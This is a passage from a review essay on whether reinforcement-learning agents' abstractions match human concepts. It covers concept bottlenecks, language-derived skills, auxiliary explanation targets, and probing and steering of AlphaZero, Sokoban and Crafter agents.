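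Kearney and Pilarski argue that a good track record isn't enough to judge an abstraction by. They draw on Alvin Goldman's example of a traveller in a district full of fake barn fronts who happens to look at the only real barn. The traveller correctly believes that it is a barn, but would have believed the same of the fakes. Likewise, a predictor that outputs random numbers will sometimes be exactly right. Whether a predictor counts as reliable depends on which situations we include, and Kearney and Pilarski hold that nothing in the world makes one set of situations the right one to use.

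Even if nothing in the world determines which steps matter most, a task does. A robot that has to avoid collisions needs to be right on the step before contact. In the calculation above, the echo is off by 1 on every such step and the cautious predictor by only 0.35, so measuring accuracy where the robot has to make a decision identifies the better predictor. The problem is averaging accuracy over all experience. A prediction that matched the true value function in every state would have no error and would also anticipate every wall. Accuracy can be a misleading measure of usefulness only when we rank imperfect answers to a question, or when the question itself is of no use to the agent.

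The argument also shifts from knowledge to usefulness, which are different. A robot might perfectly predict how the light in an empty corridor changes through the day. This prediction would be useless for finding the dock, but it still seems to be knowledge. However knowledge is defined, the elbow and Minecraft results are good reasons for designers not to select predictions by average error.

Kearney presents the Minecraft work as an argument against verificationism, the view that an agent's predictions are true if they match what it observes. The work doesn't refute Sutton's principle, which requires that knowledge be checkable but doesn't imply that any one check is enough. Sutton's chair example is a test by use. A robot that tried to brake based on the echo would discover the fault itself, much as it would discover that it couldn't sit on a picture of a chair.

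### Can a prediction mean something by itself?

*Making Meaning* goes further, concluding that a prediction alone has no meaning even for the agent. Kearney and Oxton base this on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who held that meaning needs three ingredients. In their example, someone in a forest smells smoke (sensation), associates it with fire (perception), and concludes that people are camping nearby, not that lightning has struck (generality). The last step applies a general idea to a particular case. A GVF receives sensations and relates them to a future signal, but Kearney and Oxton argue that it can't take the last step because it can't compare the experiences it blends together. They suggest that an agent might be able to take that step by combining many predictions into a model.

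Kearney and Oxton's main illustration is a wall that a GVF can't recognise when the robot hits it again. But recognising an individual wall is different from applying the general idea of a wall, and Touch arguably does something like applying the general idea when its prediction is the same at walls of different colours. The limitation also depends on the agent's inputs, which they mention can include a history of past observations. With a suitable history, a prediction could differ between a wall the agent has met before and a new one. They also acknowledge that other theories of signs don't require generality, so their conclusion depends on accepting Peirce's.

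Sutton and colleagues regard a general value function (GVF) as meaningful because its definition determines what would make it accurate. Researchers can therefore check a prediction that nobody can describe, such as one whose cumulant is a mixture of several hundred pixels. They can't check the additional predictions in Oh and colleagues' discovered learning rule this way, because those have no independently defined correct values, but they can measure how much those predictions contribute to an agent's performance.

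## Do human concepts help or hinder learning?

Whether human concepts help or hinder an agent depends largely on how the agent uses them. It may have to choose its actions from those concepts alone, or it may only have to predict them during training and can still use everything it senses.

### From observation to concept to action

A concept bottleneck is the strictest arrangement. It splits the policy into two parts:

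$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

The concept predictor $g$ turns an observation, usually an image, into values for a list of named concepts, and $f$ chooses an action from those values alone. In DoorKey, a small grid game where the agent needs a key to get through a door, one concept is whether the door is open. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) shows cases where the agent got this concept wrong and a person could fix its next action by correcting that value.

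The predictor has to learn from labelled examples. The standard method needs a label for every situation the agent meets in training. In Ye and colleagues' tests, that was between 1 and 15 million labels. At five seconds each, a million labels would take a person about 1,400 hours.

The list may also be missing concepts the agent needs. With $k$ yes-or-no concepts, the agent can distinguish at most $2^k$ situations, so with two concepts it can distinguish at most four. Raman and colleagues found that agents with two concepts scored no more than 38 out of 100 in CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart.

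Finally, the predictor makes mistakes. CartPole agents whose concept values were right 85% of the time scored at most 43, compared with 77 for agents with three concepts and 95% accuracy. Even at 95% accuracy, an agent with 11 concepts has a fully correct list on only 57% of steps if errors are independent ($0.95^{11}$). Agents in MiniGrid, another key-and-door game, still scored 93 with 95% accuracy, but that accuracy wasn't enough in Pong or in a simulation of insulin dosing.

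A value in the bottleneck that predicts a concept may also carry other information, as Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) point out in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*. For example, the value for "door open" might be slightly higher when the key is nearby, and $f$ could learn to use the difference. This could happen in Raman and colleagues' agents because they pass on the predictor's raw scores rather than a yes or no. The extra information might improve performance, but a person who corrected the value would erase that information too, with no sign of it in the label. Almudévar and colleagues add a training penalty that discourages each value from carrying anything except its concept.

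### Choosing which concepts to keep

Designers usually settle on a list by training an agent, looking at the results and revising. Raman and colleagues automate this with an algorithm called Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS). It starts from a bank of readable candidates and keeps those whose removal would make the agent confuse situations that need different actions:

1. Train an ordinary agent without concepts, and estimate its action values $Q(s,a)$.
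2. For each pair of situations, find $D$, the largest gap between their values for any one action. This is the same gap as in the loss bound for state abstractions.
3. Choose the $k$ concepts that give the smallest total $D$ over all pairs the concepts fail to tell apart. The chosen concepts must also separate at least 75% of the pairs whose best actions differ.

Suppose the docking robot meets three situations and can keep only one concept. DRS keeps "dock ahead" because the two situations that concept would merge have a $D$ of 0.1, while "bright light" would merge two with a $D$ of 0.6.

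Raman and colleagues prove that a version of DRS minimises the worst confusion. They tested a version without one of the proof's constraints, because it performed better.

Raman and colleagues let DRS keep a quarter of the concepts in each bank (3 of 12 in CartPole and 11 of 44 in MiniGrid). They compared it with choosing concepts at random, choosing those that vary most, and choosing greedily based on action values. When the concept values were always correct, DRS beat the best of these methods by 159% in CartPole, 44% in the insulin task (called Glucose), 28% in MiniGrid and 5% in the Atari game Boxing, but it did poorly in Pong. When networks had to predict the concepts from images, DRS was among the best methods in Pong too. They suggest that the concepts DRS chooses work better under uncertainty, but this doesn't explain its poor result in Pong when the concept values were always correct.

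These gains show that the choice of concepts matters a great deal. They don't show that human concepts are better than an agent's own, since every method chose from the same human list. DRS also can't give an agent a head start on a new task, because it needs another agent that has already learned something about the task without concepts. (In MiniGrid, a briefly trained one was enough.)

Accuracy and number of concepts had different effects in MiniGrid. More accurate predictors let agents learn in fewer steps, while more concepts raised the level they eventually reached. The results in CartPole were noisier. A variant called DRS-log takes errors into account when it chooses. If a concept differs between two situations and its predictor has accuracy $\delta$, the two predictions differ with probability

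$$\delta^2 + (1-\delta)^2$$

This is 0.905 at 95% accuracy and 0.745 at 85%, so under DRS-log a second concept that separates the same pair can be worth keeping. The formula's values are slightly too high because they include the case where both predictions are wrong, in which the policy would mistake each situation for the other.

Well-chosen concepts also made human corrections more useful. When a simulated user corrected half the concepts, agents using DRS scored 87% higher than the alternatives in MiniGrid and 40% higher in CartPole, but only 4% higher in Pong and 0.5% higher in Boxing.

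Raman and colleagues compared DRS directly with manual selection only on bird photographs, where a model names the species and takes no actions. Earlier researchers had selected 112 of the 312 available concepts by hand. DRS picked the same 112, and with only 80 concepts it performed within 0.6% of the manual list. But picking the concepts that vary most also reproduced the manual list, so the match is little evidence for DRS's principle. It also doesn't show how an expert's list would compare in an agent.

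### Fewer labels, or looser ones

Ye and colleagues' method, LICORICE, reduces the labelling required. It alternates between training the concept predictor and training the policy, so that the labels cover situations a competent agent encounters as well as those near the start. It also skips most consecutive frames, which are nearly identical. Among the remaining frames, it prioritises labelling those on which several copies of the predictor disagree most. If three of five copies predict that a door is open and two predict that it is closed, the disagreement is 0.4.

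LICORICE earned nearly all the reward of an agent trained on the true concept values, using 300 to 500 labels in three simple games, 3,000 in Boxing and 5,000 in Pong. That reference agent also depended on human concepts, so the comparison can't show how much those concepts limit reward. They evidently didn't limit it in CartPole and Pong, where the reference agent got the highest possible score. In Boxing it scored 86 out of 100, so a better agent may be possible.

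The "human" labels came from the games' own code or memory, so they had few of the errors people make. Ye and colleagues also tried labelling with GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can read images. Agents using its labels scored 83% and 88% of the maximum in two grid games but less than 25% in the other three. Its labels were wrong 82% of the time in Boxing and 87% in Pong. Newer models may well do better, but some of Pong's concepts are speeds, which a single image doesn't show.

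Designers can also stop treating the labels as facts. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, train a robot arm with a camera on its wrist. For the task "open the microwave door", a language model names the relevant object, the door handle, and a vision model marks its pixels in each image. The policy never receives this mask as input. It has to reconstruct the mask from its own internal features, and it earns a bonus when the reconstruction is poor:

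$$r^{\text{total}} = r^{\text{task}} + \gamma\,\text{clip}(\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}, 0, 1)$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{mask}}$ is the reconstruction error and $\gamma$ sets the size of the bonus. The error is lower for familiar views of the object, so the bonus steers the robot towards new ones.

Even when only 25% of the mask was accurate, CDE succeeded at least 70% of the time on each of five simulated tasks. An agent that received the same masks as input fell to 30% on one task, and adding a novelty bonus to that agent left it at zero on another. Much of CDE's advantage came from exploration, since removing its exploration bonus cut its average success from 88% to 44%. A physical arm lifted an object in 8 of 10 attempts without further training.

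CDE tolerates bad labels because its policy can ignore them. For the same reason, nobody can tell from the concepts how the policy chooses its actions. A person can look at the predicted mask, but the arm may be acting on something else in the image.

### Skills from a game manual

Human concepts can describe what to do as well as what is there. In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the manuals for two Atari games and a list of what the agent can observe. They asked it for a few essential skills and a reward function for each. In Seaquest, where the player commands a submarine, the final skills were fighting enemies, rescuing divers and surfacing for air. In Kangaroo, where a mother climbs past enemies to reach her child, they were navigating, handling enemies and collecting fruit.

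In the resulting system, NEXUS, each skill is a neural network that learns from its own reward. All the networks learn from every step, so a skill can improve while another is in control. Emunds and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the skill at each step:

- In the neural version, a network estimates how much game score each skill will lead to, and the agent uses the best.
- The symbolic version follows fixed rules. In Seaquest, it surfaces if oxygen is low or all the divers are aboard. Otherwise it fights if an enemy is close, rescues a diver if one is available, and fights if nothing else applies.
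- In the mixed version, which they call neuro-symbolic, rules decide which skills are allowed and a network picks among them. If oxygen is low and a diver is in view, all three Seaquest skills are allowed.

The agents trained on the normal games and were tested both on those and on versions with all threats removed, which are easier for people. The table gives averages, which for NEXUS are over six runs. PQN is an ordinary deep-learning agent given the same object data. NUDGE chooses individual actions using logical rules whose concepts people had to define, and BlendRL combines such rules with a neural policy.

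| Agent | Seaquest score | Divers collected | Divers, no threats | Kangaroo score | Level completed | Level completed, no threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PQN | 1,361 | 4.8 | 4.0 | 950 | 47.3% | 40.5% |
| NEXUS, neural | 2,101 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 1,889 | 70.6% | 58.9% |
| NEXUS, symbolic | 2,229 | 12.4 | 41.0 | 1,030 | 83.8% | 52.0% |
| NEXUS, mixed | 2,186 | 10.8 | 15.3 | 909 | 85.6% | 72.1% |
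| NUDGE | 47 | 4.1 | 7.3 | 1,522 | 110.0% | 101.7% |
| BlendRL | 2,139 | 15.8 | 55.6 | 1,956 | 101.7% | 118.3% |

(Figures above 100% presumably include progress on the next level.)

All three versions of NEXUS collected more divers and climbed further than PQN, which had learned mainly to shoot. The extra skill rewards alone don't explain this, because a single network trained on them did much worse than NEXUS.

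The simplified Seaquest separates the effect of the skills from the effect of the rules. With no enemies to shoot, PQN scored zero, and so did neural NEXUS, although it had the same skills as the other versions. Symbolic NEXUS scored 9,417. Its rule for fighting nearby enemies never applied, so it went on rescuing divers, whereas the networks had trained only with enemies present and kept behaving as they had in training. But fixed rules didn't always prevent a drop in performance. In the simplified Kangaroo, symbolic NEXUS fell from 83.8% to 52.0%.

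BlendRL collected more divers than any version of NEXUS, and both older systems got further in Kangaroo. Emunds and colleagues attribute the older systems' success in the simplified games to extensive hand-written logic. More human input may therefore still have improved performance, although the results varied widely between runs. It also made the policy harder to read. NUDGE's Seaquest policy has 16 rules with 46 conditions, while symbolic NEXUS has four conditions, not counting the neural networks that carry out its skills.

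The team also tested NEXUS on Crafter, a survival game where the player gathers materials, makes tools, fights, eats and sleeps. GPT-4o proposed five skills. NEXUS learned all of them, while PQN concentrated on some. When the researchers removed the need to drink, every version of NEXUS did at least as well as before.

### How much of the expert is gone?

NEXUS uses GPT-4o to make human concepts easier to supply, but it still relies on them. No expert had to think of "surface for air" because GPT-4o got the idea from a manual that people wrote for other people. It could express the idea in code because the agent's observations were already divided into sharks, divers and oxygen.

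The researchers also changed much of GPT-4o's output. They cut the Seaquest and Kangaroo skills from four to three, rewrote rewards, set distance and oxygen thresholds, and reordered the rules. They derived the mixed version's rules themselves and wrote all of Crafter's rewards by hand. Some edits mattered. For example, GPT-4o's code for Seaquest calculated the number of divers aboard as six minus the number in the water, so it would have treated the submarine as full whenever no divers were in the water. The final version uses the game's own counter.

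Someone had to know what "divers aboard" was supposed to mean to catch that mistake. Emunds and colleagues expect users to check the generated code, which they can do because the skills have names and readable rewards. A language model might also have suggested the heat prediction that the agent in Frost Hollow found for itself, because people have a word for heat. But it is less likely to propose an abstraction that nobody has ever described.

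### Explanations as something to predict

Language can also help an agent during training and not be used afterwards. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this use from language that defines a task and from feedback during a single attempt. An influential early example is *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (Lampinen, Roy and colleagues, 2021), in which agents had to pick the odd one out of four objects that varied in features such as colour, texture and shape. A program generated short explanations of each object's properties and of why a choice was right or wrong, and the agents learned to predict these sentences as an extra output.

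Agents trained this way solved the task more than 90% of the time. Agents trained without explanations learned it only partly in a two-dimensional world and stayed near chance in a three-dimensional one. Receiving the explanations as input didn't help, perhaps because an agent can ignore an input more easily than a training target. Learning to reconstruct the whole image wasn't enough either, although the image contains more information than the explanation.

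Explanations also determined which of several equally good rules an agent learned. In one experiment, the correct object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so the agent couldn't tell from reward which feature mattered. Agents without explanations relied on colour. If the explanations mentioned only shape, the agents chose by shape more than 85% of the time once the features no longer picked out the same object, and the same held for the other features. A designer who worries about shortcuts could use explanations to change how an agent generalises without changing its reward.

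The words may not have been essential. The agents started with no knowledge of language, and Lampinen and colleagues expect that other targets identifying the same features could work as well. If so, the agents benefited because somebody had specified the relevant features.

Later work has extended the idea. Nasir, James and colleagues (2026), in *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning*, train an agent to predict a five-line description of its position, goal, current subgoal, last action and inventory. The simulator fills in the description, so nobody has to label anything. They tested 60 grid tasks where reward comes only at the end:

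| Type of task | Result |
|---|---|
| The goal object is already there | Agents did well with or without descriptions |
| The agent must make the object, then reach or hold it | Descriptions helped on all 15 tasks, often greatly |
| The agent must make the object and put it beside another | Descriptions helped considerably on almost half, but results were poor overall |
| The agent must also line up objects on the way | Agents failed with or without descriptions |

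On one of the harder tasks, an agent that predicted only the goals and subgoals in the description earned about 0.1, while one that predicted only its position and the effect of its last action did well. The agent sees only a small area in front of it, so the description also contains facts it cannot observe directly. Nasir and colleagues didn't test whether the same facts would help as much in numerical form.

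Text can be a useful input when it tells the agent something new about the game it is playing. *Language-conditioned world model improves policy generalization by reading environmental descriptions* (2025) describes an agent that links sentences about a game's dynamics to the objects on screen. This agent generalised to unseen games better than earlier agents did.

### A head start or a limit

*Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (Kumar, Correa and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that the same concepts can both help and hurt learning. In its task, an agent uncovers tiles on a four-by-four board and tries to find all the red ones without revealing white ones. People made some of the boards by filling in tiles so that each board seemed to follow a very simple rule. A neural network made the others by imitating the statistics of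 the human boards but not the thinking behind them.

All the agents trained on human boards. People described these boards in phrases such as "U shape", and some agents also had to predict a numerical encoding of the descriptions. These agents did better than the basic agent on new human boards and worse on the machine's boards. Training with descriptions that only listed the row and column of each red tile improved performance on both kinds of board. Human concepts therefore biased the agents toward the kinds of patterns people like, which helped only on boards that had such patterns.

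The effect also appeared without human words. Kumar and colleagues used a program that learned to draw the boards and saved useful sequences of steps as new commands. One of these commands drew the same U shape. Agents trained to predict the program's encodings of the boards also did better on human boards than on machine boards, though the program had formed its commands from boards that people had made.

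The experiment measured a bias, not an absolute limit. None of the agents trained on the machine's boards. One that did might have overcome the bias, because its policy could still use everything on the board. An agent with a concept bottleneck could not do the same if its list of concepts lacked a distinction it needed. Lampinen and colleagues similarly warn that in fields people don't understand well, such as protein structure, forcing a system to follow simple explanations could do harm if the subject is irreducibly complex. They suggest that having the system predict explanations is safer than requiring it to use symbolic representations.

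Human concepts are therefore most likely to help when reward is rare, when the task resembles what people already understand, or when conditions will change in ways people can foresee, as with the missing sharks in Seaquest. If the agent has plenty of experience and the useful distinctions are unfamiliar to people, designers have good reason to use the concepts as training targets and leave the policy's input unrestricted. However, they could then no longer fix a wrong action by correcting a single entry, and that ability may matter more than a small gain in reward if an operator has to step in.

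## Do learned abstractions turn out to be understandable anyway?

An agent that learns without human help can still form abstractions that people recognise. In Frost Hollow, for example, the successful agents mostly predicted their own heat. If this happened reliably, designers could let agents learn freely and label their abstractions afterwards. Two hypotheses give reasons to expect that it will.

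### Two hypotheses

In 2021, the alignment researcher John Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis, which starts from the observation that most details of a system make no difference far away from it. A few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, summarize nearly everything about the gas in a balloon that matters from outside, so we can predict how the balloon will behave without knowing the position of every molecule. Wentworth hypothesizes that people's ordinary concepts are summaries of this kind, and that a wide variety of other learners would arrive at roughly the same ones. If so, a robot that learned to get around buildings would have a concept something like "wall", even if nobody had built it in.

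Evidence that capable learners in the same environment form different concepts would count against the hypothesis, and so would evidence that they share concepts with one another but not with people.

In *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues proposed the diversity hypothesis, which holds that readable features tend to arise if, and only if, an agent's training is varied enough at the relevant level of abstraction. Their evidence came from CoinRun, a platform game whose levels a program generates. Agents trained on more levels had more features that the researchers could interpret. This makes sense because an agent that sees only a few levels can memorise accidental details of each, which mean nothing to a person. Unreadable features after varied training would count against the hypothesis, as would readable features after narrow training.

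Both hypotheses are hard to refute in practice, since a researcher who can't interpret a feature can always blame the tools. Supporting them is easier, but it requires finding a human concept that an agent learned without being taught it, and then showing that the agent uses the concept.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a good place to look because it learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched its network for human concepts at many points during a million training steps. They used linear probes. A probe is a small model that tries to recover a concept from the network's internal activations, while the network itself stays fixed:

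$$g(z_d) = w^\top z_d + b$$

Here $z_d$ is the list of activations at layer $d$, and the probe learns only the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a chess engine that evaluates positions with formulas people wrote. The researchers programmed 116 others, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on separate positions. On yes-or-no concepts, a probe scored 0 if it did no better than a coin flip and 1 if it was always right, so 90% accuracy gave a score of 0.8.

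A probe might do well because the concept is obvious from the board, not because the network learned anything. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw input and on an untrained network. For many concepts, both scored poorly, so training had evidently made these concepts easier to recover. As the network trained, scores often stayed low for about 32,000 steps and then rose quickly, with most of the improvement in the first ten of its 20 layers.

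The researchers approximated AlphaZero's estimate of who would win with a weighted combination of these concepts. When they used only the number of each type of piece, the weights settled near the pieces' conventional values after about 128,000 training steps. When they used broader concepts, material and space mattered early in training, and king safety and mobility became important later. Before seeing these results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games between versions of AlphaZero and saw a similar order.

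Two concepts fit the optimistic view less well. The probe for Stockfish's "threats" score improved at first but got worse as AlphaZero became stronger. The probe for "imbalance" worked in the early layers but could not recover the concept from the last layer before the network's outputs branch off. Imbalance also had almost no weight in AlphaZero's estimate. A researcher who probed only the early layers might have wrongly concluded that AlphaZero relies on imbalance to judge positions.

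The evidence on whether separate learners converge is also mixed. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), an earlier version of the study, reports that concepts developed in remarkably consistent ways when the team repeated the training. But in one well-known opening, two of four training runs gave one defence a probability of about 90%, while the other two strongly favoured a different one. Many experts consider the two defences equally good, so the runs may have learned the same concepts and differed only in choosing between two moves of similar strength.

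McGrath and colleagues also broke the activations into factors without using any human concepts, and they could not explain most of the factors in the later layers. AlphaZero's early layers therefore support the natural abstraction hypothesis much better than its later ones do. The decline of "threats" raises the possibility that an agent learns human concepts and later replaces them with better ones, although this was only one concept in one game.

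### Concepts that people did not already have

A probe needs somebody to supply the concept. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from the network instead. AlphaZero chooses a move by searching through possible continuations, so the researchers could compare the line of play it preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a vector $v$ that separates the two and has as few non-zero entries as possible:

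$$\min \|v\|_1 \quad\text{such that}\quad v^\top z_t^+ \ge v^\top z_t^- \;\text{ for all } t$$

The activations $z_t^+$ come from step $t$ of the preferred line, and $z_t^-$ from the same step of a rejected one. The vector $v$ may then represent whatever made AlphaZero prefer the plan. The inequality is reversed for things that AlphaZero's plans avoid.

This produced many candidates, and the researchers filtered them in three ways:

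1. They used only positions where a stronger and a slightly weaker version of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, so that the concepts would be advanced ones.
2. They trained an earlier copy of AlphaZero on example positions for each concept and checked whether it then chose the full version's moves in new examples. This teachability step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
3. They kept a concept only if activations from AlphaZero's own games could reconstruct it better than activations from human games could. This eliminated 27.1% of the rest.

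Of every 1,000 candidates that reached the second step, about 17 would survive.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of these concepts. Each attempted four puzzles for each of three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move:

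| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, which seems too small, because even if the changes were as close together as those counts allow, the standard error over 13 concepts would be about 0.32. The gain would still probably not be due to chance, but the evidence for it is weaker than the published figure suggests.

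It is also unclear whether the grandmasters learned the particular concepts or just started to look for the strange moves that AlphaZero tends to play. Schut and colleagues acknowledge the second possibility but doubt that it explains much, because players at this level routinely look for such moves. A control group that studied unrelated AlphaZero solutions could have shown which explanation was right. The researchers did run this control on the network students, which learned a concept faster from examples of it than from random positions.

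The study therefore provides some evidence that the best human players can learn abstractions missing from human games. It can't show how many of AlphaZero's abstractions are like this, because the second filter had already removed every concept that another learner did not pick up from examples.

People may also learn to use an abstraction that they can't name. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square from which a pawn can chase it away. The pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as exploiting an opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but they warn that their descriptions may not capture such concepts fully. A chess player can manage with examples, but a regulator would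 need a description in words to write a rule about the concept.

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, tested whether concept vectors can influence AlphaZero's moves. For each known strategic theme tested, the researchers used 100 puzzles and shifted the network's activations towards the theme's vector. AlphaZero then solved more of the puzzles, and the improvement was largest for the vectors that had identified their concepts most accurately.

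### A plan inside a Sokoban agent

Researchers have made the most progress on this question with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that nobody had taught to plan. The agent has no explicit model of its environment, unlike MuZero, which uses one to plan.

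Their agent's network keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board at each of its three layers. Bush and colleagues guessed that these numbers might encode whether a box will ever be pushed off the square and, if so, in which direction. For each of the five possible answers $k$ (up, down, left, right and never), the probe learns a vector $w_k$. It then gives the answer with the highest score:

$$l_k = w_k^\top g$$

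where $g$ is the list of 32 numbers. A second set of probes predicted from which direction the agent would next step onto the square. The researchers got the correct answers by letting the agent finish each game and seeing what it did.

The probes did far better than probes that saw only the board. When the researchers drew the probes' answers as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets as the network computed. When the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the arrows forecast what it would do more accurately, as we would expect if it was improving a plan.

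To check that the agent used this plan, Bush and colleagues edited it. They built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a longer one. They then added the probe's own vectors to the network's activations:

$$g' = g + w_k$$

On squares along the short route they added the vector for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the vector for the direction that leads along it. If the agent was following the plan, it should now have taken the long route. The table shows how often it did so and solved the level:

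| Layer edited | Agent's own route | Same, random vectors | Box's route | Same, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors of similar size diverted the agent surprisingly often, so merely disturbing the network is sometimes enough. But the probes' vectors worked much better, especially at the third layer, which is strong evidence that the agent acts on what the probes found.

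In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read a similar agent's plan without probes. They treated each of the 32 numbers as a separate map of the board, called a channel, and inspected all 96 channels across the three layers. In 59 channels, high values marked the future path of the agent or a box. Another 16 marked objects or the next move, and the remaining 21 had no pattern they could describe.

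Erasing what the 59 path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the agent's success rate by 57.6%. Doing the same to the 37 unlabelled channels reduced it by 10.5%, compared with 41.3% for a random 37 of the path channels. This is good evidence that the plan is mostly in the path channels. The unlabelled channels may still be important, because the test erased only stored information and let the network recompute each channel from the current situation.

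Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the network builds a plan. Some of its weights extend a path one square at a time in the channel's direction. Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and cancel it, so another route can replace it. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but the researchers used this finding to enable it to solve a 40×40 level, by multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4.

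They criticise probes for finding representations that predict behaviour but don't cause it, since a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. In their test, they tried to change the agent's next action. For the agent's own movement, edits based on probes succeeded 20.7% of the time, compared with 53.2% for edits to the labelled channels. For box movement, the gap was small (82.5% against 86.3%). Together with Bush and colleagues' results, this suggests that probes can find vectors that change behaviour but may also pick up irrelevant activity.

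These agents are unusually easy to interpret. Their designers used a network whose layout matches the board square by square, and the player can move in only four directions, so the researchers had a good idea of what to look for and where. Taufeeque and colleagues found the main parts of the mechanism in four more networks they trained separately, but these had the same design. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in an agent with a different kind of network, and say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

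### Changing one thing and watching the value

Researchers can also learn about an abstraction from how an agent's estimates respond to small changes. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) did this in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* with an agent trained for 10 billion steps on the survival game Crafter. The agent received a reward of 1 the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, and gained or lost 0.1 with each change in its health.

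The researchers changed only one or two things in a saved situation and checked whether the agent's value estimate changed as the game's rules imply it should. For example, mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, so they made four versions of each situation: with both the diamond and the pickaxe, with each alone, and with neither. They counted the test as passed if the version with both had the highest estimated value. Random estimates would pass 25% of the time.

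| Expected result | Situations | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| A diamond and an iron pickaxe together are worth most | 3,483 | 95.6% |
| Iron and a stone pickaxe together are worth most | 6,567 | 87.7% |
| A ripe plant is worth more than an unripe one | 1,883 | 99.3% |
| Nearby water adds most value when health and water are low | 9,473 | 82.3% |
| A nearby cow adds most value when health and food are low | 9,692 | 83.2% |

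The situations for the first three tests came from just before the agent collected the item, so these tests show that the value function detects a reward one step away, but not that it can estimate the value of a diamond on the other side of the map. All the results come from a single training run.

Naderi and colleagues found the most interesting abstraction without planning to look for it. When they plotted the agent's value estimates over a game, the estimates fell towards zero as the agent collected more tools. Each achievement is rewarded only once, so an agent with a full inventory has less reward left to earn, and because the agent has no memory, its inventory is a convenient measure of its progress. To test whether the estimates depended on the inventory, they swapped inventories between early and late situations from the same game. The late inventory lowered the estimate in both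 situations in 89.1% of 10,000 games. An expert might not have predicted this abstraction, but it is easy to understand once pointed out.

It can also hide other knowledge. The agent needs a wood pickaxe to collect stone, which is common in Crafter. Yet adding the pickaxe to a situation with stone typically lowers the estimate, because the fuller inventory has a stronger effect. Applying the diamond test to stone would therefore suggest that the agent had not learned that it needs the pickaxe, even though it collected stone in practically every game.

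The estimates also helped explain why the agent ended 69% of its games by walking into lava. Dying this way carried no penalty, while running out of food or water reduced its reward by 0.1 for each point of health it lost. In 99.2% of cases, its food, water or energy was nearly exhausted just before it entered the lava, and in 71.8% its estimate of future reward was negative. When the researchers trained an agent with a penalty of 2 for dying, it stopped walking into lava and did better on the two hardest achievements. An engineer might have found the same fix by watching the games and rereading the reward rules, but the negative estimates pointed directly to the cause.

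### Groups that people can describe

State groups are harder to test this way because a researcher first has to find them. Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal (2024), in *Exploring Semantic Clustering in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Video Games*, gave a standard agent a module that compresses its features to two dimensions and sorts them into eight groups. They tested it on games with generated levels, where situations can look different but call for the same behaviour. The module had little effect on the agent's scores.

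Fifteen people watched clips from each group in two of three games. They rated whether the clips showed one consistent skill, whether a written description fitted, and whether the skills helped them understand the agent. The average ratings were between 4.1 and 4.5 out of 5. However, the raters could see the descriptions and did not have to predict anything, so the ratings show that the descriptions seemed reasonable but not that the raters understood the agent.

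The agent's behaviour in one group in the game Ninja was easy to describe, but the obvious description was wrong about the cause. The player has to reach a mushroom at the far right, and in the description of the group, the agent moves to the right edge and touches it. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the agent entered this group when the wall at the right came into view, whether or not there was a mushroom. In one game it saw such a wall without a mushroom and walked back and forth on a ledge for a long time.

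The agent also only partly formed these groups itself, because the training pushed features in the same group closer together and the policy received the group's code as an input. A plot of the standard agent's features showed no clear groups, although its levels were just as varied. This counts against the diversity hypothesis, but only weakly, because such plots are unstable and the features may be readable in some other way.

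### When the human concepts don't fit

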